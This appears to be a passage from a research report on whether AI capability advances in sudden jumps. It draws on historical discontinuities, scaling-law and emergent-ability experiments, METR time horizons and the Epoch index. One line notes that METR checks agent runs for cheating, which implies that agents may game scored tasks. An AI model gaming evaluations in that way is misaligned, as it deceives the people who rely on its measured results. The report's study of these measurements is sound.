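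A possible sudden jump in image recognition was AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition and led much of the field to take up deep learning. The winning programs mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. Its gain of 9.4 percentage points in one year would have taken almost four years at the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead. In *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AI Impacts prefers scales on which halving a small error counts for more than reducing a large one by a percentage point. These put AlexNet four or six years ahead. All three figures rest on a trend of only two data points, which can't establish whether the earlier progress was typical.

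AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, looked more abrupt. Silver (2016) reports that it won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Many people had thought a win over a professional was at least ten years away, but that was an expectation rather than a measured trend. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, quotes the president of the British Go Association calling AlphaGo a "large, sudden jump in strength", then asks how sudden the jump really was.

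Brundage argues that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, but that the schedule was based on the progress of small teams with modest computers. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, shows how large the hardware gap was. Programs at a November 2014 event ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in its October 2015 match. If Go programs gain as much from each tenfold increase in computing as Thompson and colleagues found, 600 times as many processors would be worth very roughly 700 Elo points. Brundage concludes that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo departed from the trend once its hardware, data and staff are taken into account. Hardware doesn't explain all of AlphaGo's strength, because the version that won 99.8% of its games against other programs ran on a single machine.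 A large company had put unusual effort into a neglected problem and had also found a better method, and the results don't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a stronger candidate for a sudden jump. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016, after a decade of little progress. The first AlphaFold raised it to 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2021 that AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

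AI Impacts finished its count before AlphaFold 2 appeared, but its formula can be applied to these scores. The gain of 28 points from 2018 to 2020 equaled three years of progress at the 2016 to 2018 pace, so AlphaFold 2 was only one year early. If scores had been rising by a point a year before 2016, then the 47 points gained by 2020 put the field 43 years ahead of that trend. The 43-year figure is closer to how biologists experienced the change, though someone watching the 2018 contest should have expected something closer to the 2016 to 2018 pace. Two other teams also scored above 52 in 2018, so the field as a whole was already speeding up, and the scores fit a change in the rate of progress at least as well as a sudden jump.

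### How far to trust the numbers

The most serious weakness is that AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps and even paid for examples. Its researchers acknowledge this and call their figures a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. They add that they may have missed some jumps because they studied some trends over only part of their history. Grace also came to think jumps were less rare than she had supposed, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not expected any.

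Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. After reading quickly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of these, or four technologies (8%), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

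Sempere's judgments are one person's impressions and are looser than AI Impacts' measurements. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that the two lists shared eight technologies. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. That roughly matches Sempere's guess of a third.

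An invention can matter enormously in the long run without producing a jump when it arrives. The MOSFET, the type of transistor in modern chips, appears to be an example. Sempere listed it as a probable big jump because it made Moore's law possible. Commenters on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* replied that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and that the trend in Nordhaus's record of computing power per dollar hardly changes around 1959, when the MOSFET appeared.

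The data are also thin in places. Grace says she has corrected too many errors to believe none remain, but she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. The assumed curve is a bigger worry. Royal Navy ships grew roughly along a hyperbola, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400.

AI Impacts found that the choice of measure matters a great deal. It separated single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of product performance, which are closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker. Of the 16 features, 11 had a large jump, robust or not, but none of the six performance measures did. This supports the idea that progress is smoother in what people care about most, but six cases are few. Even if 39% of all performance measures had large jumps, a sample of six would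 contain none about 5% of the time.

A commenter on Sempere's post argued that, with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous. The commenter thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. European ships, for example, improved gradually for their builders but not for Tokugawa Japan. Sempere replied that the post had classed radar as a jump, even though engineers improved it in several steps, because heavy state funding during the war made progress so fast. Sempere added that radar had also affected German decisions by making German submarines much less effective. The objection is a good reason not to use smooth charts to reassure people outside the field, but it applies less to forecasters, who need a measure they can follow before the effects arrive.

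Chess and ImageNet, the two AI trends, had no jumps of ten years or more, but this is very weak evidence that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies. Since 53% of all the trends had such a jump, two picked at random would both lack one about 22% of the time.

### A base rate for forecasters

A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a large robust jump in one particular measure is 0.1% a year, or about 0.5% over five years. Sempere's figures also give about 0.1% a year, since roughly 10% of technologies ever have such a jump and those that do have about a 1% chance each year. For AI, Sempere raised these figures to 30% and 2%, which gives about 3% over five years, but called the adjustment unprincipled. In its assessment of AGI, AI Impacts found the arguments that AI is especially prone to jumps uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

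The 14% figure is instead the chance that AI, in getting from its present level to some higher one, passes a given point on the way as part of a large jump. That makes it more useful for anyone asking whether AI will reach human-level performance suddenly, though it is more likely too high than too low because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. A commenter on the conversation about gradualism similarly argued that Sempere's 24% covers the whole history of a field, so the chance of a jump at the particular moment when AI becomes generally intelligent must be much lower.

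Both rates are for a single measure chosen in advance. If there were 100 independent measures of AI ability, each with a 0.1% chance of a large jump in a given year, the chance of at least one such jump that year would be nearly 10%. Real measures of AI tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a large jump in at least one ability is much more likely than a large jump in the specific ability a forecaster is following.

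The bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate, so a jump of a given size counts for fewer years in a fast-moving field like AI. If the effectiveness of explosives had been doubling every seven months, like the measure of AI capability at the start of this report, the 2,250-fold leap of 1945 would have been worth six and a half years and would not have made the list. To be ten years ahead of such a trend, an AI system would have to improve on its predecessors by a factor of about 145,000. A commenter on Sempere's post similarly calculated in 2020 that a secret project that spent $1 trillion, when the largest known ones cost about $100 million, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in training compute.

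The low base rate is therefore partly a result of AI Impacts' threshold, and it does not guarantee that AI will stay close to its trend. Leads of two to six years, such as those of the transformer, AlexNet and the chess programs of 2008, fall below that threshold, so the statistics leave them out. On a trend that doubles every seven months, a three-year lead is a factor of about 35.

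## Experiments on whether AI abilities appear suddenly with scale

Case studies can show that a technology improved suddenly, but nobody can rerun history to find out why. AI researchers can come closer to doing so by training language models of the same design at several sizes, keeping everything else as similar as they can, and measuring which abilities change and how abruptly.

### Scaling laws

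A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures its prediction error. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so perfect prediction would mean a loss of zero. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for how loss depends on scale, a version of which Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress:

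loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain at any scale, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so a hundredfold increase in compute is enough to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. If α and β are both 0.3, this halves both fractions, since 10^0.3 is about 2, and so halves the part of the loss above *E*. Each further halving takes another hundredfold increase in compute. This relationship is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

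Such laws can forecast a model's loss accurately. Marin, an open research project, trained a series of models called Delphi and registered a forecast for the largest one in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the final training run and came within 0.2% of its loss, according to Marin's description of the model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

The smoothness depends on careful engineering, though. Two famous studies reached different conclusions about how to spend extra compute: a 2020 study found that models should grow much faster than their training data, and a 2022 study found that both should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the conflict to choices of method that mainly affect small models. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four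 combinations of settings at each model size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256.

### Abilities missing from small models

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better on average, but it doesn't show which tasks the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart, scores stay close to the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the scores of small models.

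They collected dozens of cases from published work. In most, the model saw a few solved examples in its prompt and then had to solve a new problem.

| Ability | Model in which it appeared | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
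| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully when questions invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a failure can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was unsuitable. Google's PaLM later passed the test with no major change of design, after its developers increased its size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

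That step is also a weakness in the evidence, because PaLM's larger model used about ten times as much compute as the smaller one, with no model in between. A steep but steady rise within that gap would look like a jump, just as sparse records of other technologies can make a change of slope look like one. The thresholds can also change. Wei and colleagues note that better training data may lower them. Training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

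### Whether the scoring rule makes the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in ability came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is *p*¹⁰.

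| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three of the five errors but raises the strict score by only 11 points. Going from 80% to 95% removes half as many errors but adds 49 points. Small tests exaggerate the effect because a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each question will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so seem to have no ability.

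Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly with scale, using GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when only fully correct answers counted. The jump disappeared when the team rescored the same answers by how many edits it would take to correct them. It also disappeared under the strict score once they added enough test questions to detect very low success rates, and even the smallest model did better than chance.

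Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks with 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under two rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. That figure is the share of claimed jumps found under these strict rules, not the share that vanished under gentler ones. They could rescore only one other family of models, LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On the tasks where they compared strict and gentler rules, LaMDA's jumps also vanished under the gentler ones.

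The argument is better at explaining why scores stay near zero for so long than why they then rise quickly. To go from 10% to 90% on the ten-step problem, a model has to cut its error rate per step from about 21% to 1%. On a hundred-step problem, it has to go from about 2.3% to 0.1%. Both are roughly twentyfold reductions, so a longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it easier to complete. If a model goes from 10% to 90% with ten times as much compute, its error rate per step must also have fallen very fast.

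Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring could explain the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models whose accuracy had not changed. They thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

Smooth scores can also mislead on such tests, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. Suppose two models ignore the question on a four-option test whose right answers are evenly spread. One is always certain of the first option and scores 1.5 on average. The other gives every option 25% and scores 0.75, but it can't tell a right answer from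 a wrong one either. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore come partly from more cautious guessing.

### When only a complete answer will do

For many uses, the strict score is the right one. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. For people who need the whole answer, the sudden rise is real even if the model improved gradually, much as Willison suggested about coding agents. But a reader who wants the gist of a foreign newspaper can use a translation with a few errors, so to that reader the same model would seem to improve gradually.

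If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster could predict the rise by measuring accuracy on the individual steps. But small errors in that measure matter more as the task gets longer. Suppose a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step, and the true figure could be anywhere from 93% to 97%. The chance of completing ten steps is then between 48% and 74%, which is still a useful forecast. For a hundred steps, it is between 0.07% and 5%, a nearly seventyfold range. The calculation also assumes that a mistake is final. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better, so a forecaster would have to predict that skill too.

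### Different results from the same training

The dispute was still open in October 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The most useful new evidence came from training the same model many times with different random seeds, which determine the model's starting values and often the order of its training data. Most scaling studies train only one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

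Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, while the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. No model succeeded below a certain depth, but this threshold came well before the size at which most models succeeded.

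The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on loss, so strict scoring had not created them. Partly retrained versions of a larger language model, Qwen2.5, also split into two groups on MMLU. This result is modest, because the groups differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in multiple-choice format. The failing group scored near 0%, and the other scored around the 25% expected from guessing or somewhat better.

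Abilities also appear at random times during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. In a single training run, the probability of the right answer stayed tiny and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

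The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the leap, that version recovered most of the ability. This is strong evidence that something inside the model changed quickly. But these are tiny models doing simple tasks, and GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

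Random variation can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose 30% of training runs at one size would learn a skill, and 70% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence, and a 9% chance of seeing the reverse. AI companies can rarely afford to train a frontier model several times, so outsiders see only one of the possible results.

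### How often a single task follows a predictable curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common predictable tasks are. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, 18 (39%) showed a straight-line relationship between performance and loss after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, was too noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly. Most tasks were therefore hard to forecast, but sudden improvement was only one of several reasons.

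The 39% figure depends on the experiments used to calculate it. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study, three showed clearly different trends there. Performance on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. Performance on a reading test appeared to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

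*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports more success, finding that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a direct scaling law in training compute. The conflict with less successful attempts is smaller than it seems, because this approach uses only models that already score above chance, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). It therefore extends a rise in accuracy that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting when the rise will begin.

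The same applies to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its record so far. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. This is good evidence that flexible forecasts beat a fixed formula, but the network needs a record to work from.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

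Small models that score zero on a hard task may still help predict when larger ones will succeed. Marin found that accuracy on its benchmarks stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even as the probabilities the models gave to correct answers improved smoothly. It therefore forecast accuracy in two stages, first predicting those probabilities from compute, then using other developers' models to convert them into accuracy.

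Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models varying amounts of extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, they could use how that scale changed with the amount of extra training to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without it.

Van Adrichem and colleagues used hints, which worked over a much longer range. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of its words hidden. In another, a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token the weaker model writes. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The team therefore fitted a single S-curve to both:

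accuracy = S-curve(*a* × log(compute) + *b* × hint level + *c*)

The full version also has a minimum score and an adjustable ceiling. Small models provide plenty of data at high hint levels, and setting the hint level to zero then gives a forecast for a large model without hints.

The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, solved 25.9% of a set of school maths problems. The hint method predicted this score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the worst case, the ordinary method predicted almost 100% on competition maths for a model that scored 12%.

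These are the best results so far against the claim that nobody can foresee emergent abilities, but they have several limits. The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't forecast when AI will solve unsolved problems. All the models already existed when the team made its forecasts. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that then failed to appear. Luck affected accuracy here too. On the Delphi models, the average error was 3.3 points when the team used several seeds at each size but 10.2 points with only one.

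### Whether reinforcement learning scales as smoothly

The scaling laws above describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time studying how this scales. They found that an S-curve fitted better than a power law:

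gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ compute)^*B*)

*M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, the model has made 75% of that gain at three times *M* and 90% at nine times *M*.

Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours of a training run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, a far shorter range than Marin's 300-fold forecast. They also tested on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, where prediction is easiest.

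Each training recipe had its own curve, and some that looked better at first had lower ceilings. One small change, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Even a perfect extrapolation of the earlier curve would have been wrong once someone found that fix.

Gains in one subject are a poor guide to gains in another. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Scaling curves also predicted later performance better for some training problems and test subjects than for others.

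Reinforcement learning can also turn a rare success into a common one, which may look like a new ability. Before this training, Qwen3 solved BoxNet puzzles in 3.8% of single attempts, but it solved 34% of the puzzles at least once when given 1,024 attempts at each. After it, these figures rose to 9.9% and 51%. Testing a model with many attempts can therefore give early warning of abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

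The choice of score also matters outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that an AI system's average reward doesn't rise smoothly with compute, but its Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The study could extrapolate the Elo rating over a range of up to a hundredfold.

### From a level of compute to a date

Averages can be predictable even when each ability appears suddenly and partly by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 abilities, and each independently has a 30% chance of appearing in the next model. The number that appear will be between about 270 and 330 about 95% of the time, but a forecaster still can't tell whether any particular ability will be among them. Real abilities are not independent, so the total is less certain than in this example, but it is still easier to predict than a single ability.

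Misjudging how much compute a task requires also means misjudging when AI will be able to do it. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so an estimate that is off by a factor of ten shifts the date by about 17 months, and one that is off by a factor of a hundred shifts it by almost three years. Errors of this size are plausible. Even on simple arithmetic, Wei and colleagues put the jump in performance at about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3 and 10²³ for LaMDA, a difference equal to about a year's growth in training compute.

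Developers also change their methods, which scaling experiments hold fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can substantially change performance on a task without any change in pretraining compute. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the next, larger model will be better on average, but should give a range of several years for when AI will first succeed at a task on which every current model scores zero.

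## Measurements of frontier AI capability from 2019 to 2026

Scaling experiments vary the amount of compute and hold the method fixed. AI companies change both from one frontier model to the next, so only repeated measurements of the models can show how fast they are improving. Two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have a wide enough range for this.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

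According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating.

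METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts for as much as going from one minute to two. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

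A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about a fifth of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon but fail about 3.5% of one-minute tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the estimate.

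A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to the project, as a contractor or new employee would be. Someone who knows the code may finish much sooner, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes that person two hours.

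### A faster trend since 2024

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Results from later models strengthened the evidence that growth had sped up. The table uses rounded METR figures that Lee (2026) collected in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

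| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The trend's apparent speed also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models.

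| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× and 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× and 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× and 17× |

The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the later trend steeper. Estimated growth since 2024 rose from 10-fold to 17-fold a year mainly because METR changed its test. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

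The doubling time since 2024 is still shorter than over the whole period on both the original and the revised tasks, but how much shorter depends on which set is used. The trend since 2024 is also based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

These measurements cover software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, using less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so no single number can summarize what AI can do.

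### When models outgrow the test

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the interval is so wide. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR finds a model's limit by seeing where it starts to fail, and Opus 4.6 failed too rarely to give a firm upper bound. The human times were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its whole collection.

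The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or slightly more than two years of progress at the old seven-month pace. Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours two and a half months earlier, so the lower end would mean almost no progress since then. Taken at face value, the 12-hour estimate would mean 1.3 doublings in that time. By AI Impacts' formula, that estimate put Opus 4.6 about five weeks ahead of the trend since 2024, or nearly six months ahead of the trend since 2019. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or just a statistical artefact.

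In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer test tasks would help, but Cotra doubts that the measure still makes sense once it reaches weeks of work. One person has to fix a small bug alone because each step depends on the last, but a team of people or agents could divide a year-long project into parts. If every long project were a collection of two-week tasks, an agent that could reliably do two-week tasks could do a project of any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

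*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

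These results show that success on checkable tasks does not carry over fully to work that needs judgement. They can't show whether judgement is improving slowly, because models may improve while still scoring zero, as small models did in the scaling experiments. Several more rounds of the same test would settle that.

### Why steady gains in ability can produce sudden scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of a test's upper limit by linking many tests. Ho and colleagues based the method on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have taken different tests. The theory places each student's ability and each question's difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. For the index, AI models replace the students and whole benchmarks replace the questions:

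score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−α × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is high if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores. This allows two models to be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

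The best models' ability, estimated without using dates, rose at a steady 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67). Ability also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A gain of 0.55 units, or one year's progress, corresponded to a horizon 7.6 times as long, which means the horizon doubled about every four months. The agreement is reassuring because the two groups built their measures differently, although both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

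In the next table, ability rises by exactly one unit a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score if α is 1 | Score if α is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 95% |

Ability improves gradually in both cases. But on the benchmark with tasks of similar difficulty, models would fail almost every task for two years, then rise from 5% to 95% in the next two.

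When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment in it and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the setup raised its score by nearly 30 points.

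Steady progress could explain a rise from 1% to 79% in eight months only if the benchmark were extremely steep. That rise requires α × ability to increase by about 5.9. If ability grows by one unit a year, α would have to be about 9, three times the steeper value in the table. Otherwise, the skill that ARC-AGI-3 tests must have improved faster than general ability, perhaps because developers worked on it directly. The March and November scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

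The index has moved less abruptly. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the index's current scale, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress. The average rise from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 to Fable 5.2's score was about 19 points a year. That suggests some acceleration, but the estimate uses only two models.

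A single index also hides differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that concentrates on coding can therefore seem to programmers to be leaping ahead while its models' general ability grows at the usual pace.

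### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. A June review by Epoch AI put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was in practice at discovering them. Seven months was enough to alarm people responsible for computer security, but it is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required to call an advance a jump.

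The models that came next provide a better test, because their lead over the old trend should have kept growing only if the rate itself had changed, as in the worked example at the start of this report. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch index, the AECI. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The AECI scores of unreleased models rule that out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October, and they continued the faster rise.

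The data may still contain a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the scores and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Mythos began a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so a one-time increase in size may account for some of the step. If the line is instead fitted with a single bend and no step, the later slope is about 1.9 times the earlier one. The two fits give similar forecasts for the next year.

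### What METR found inside Anthropic

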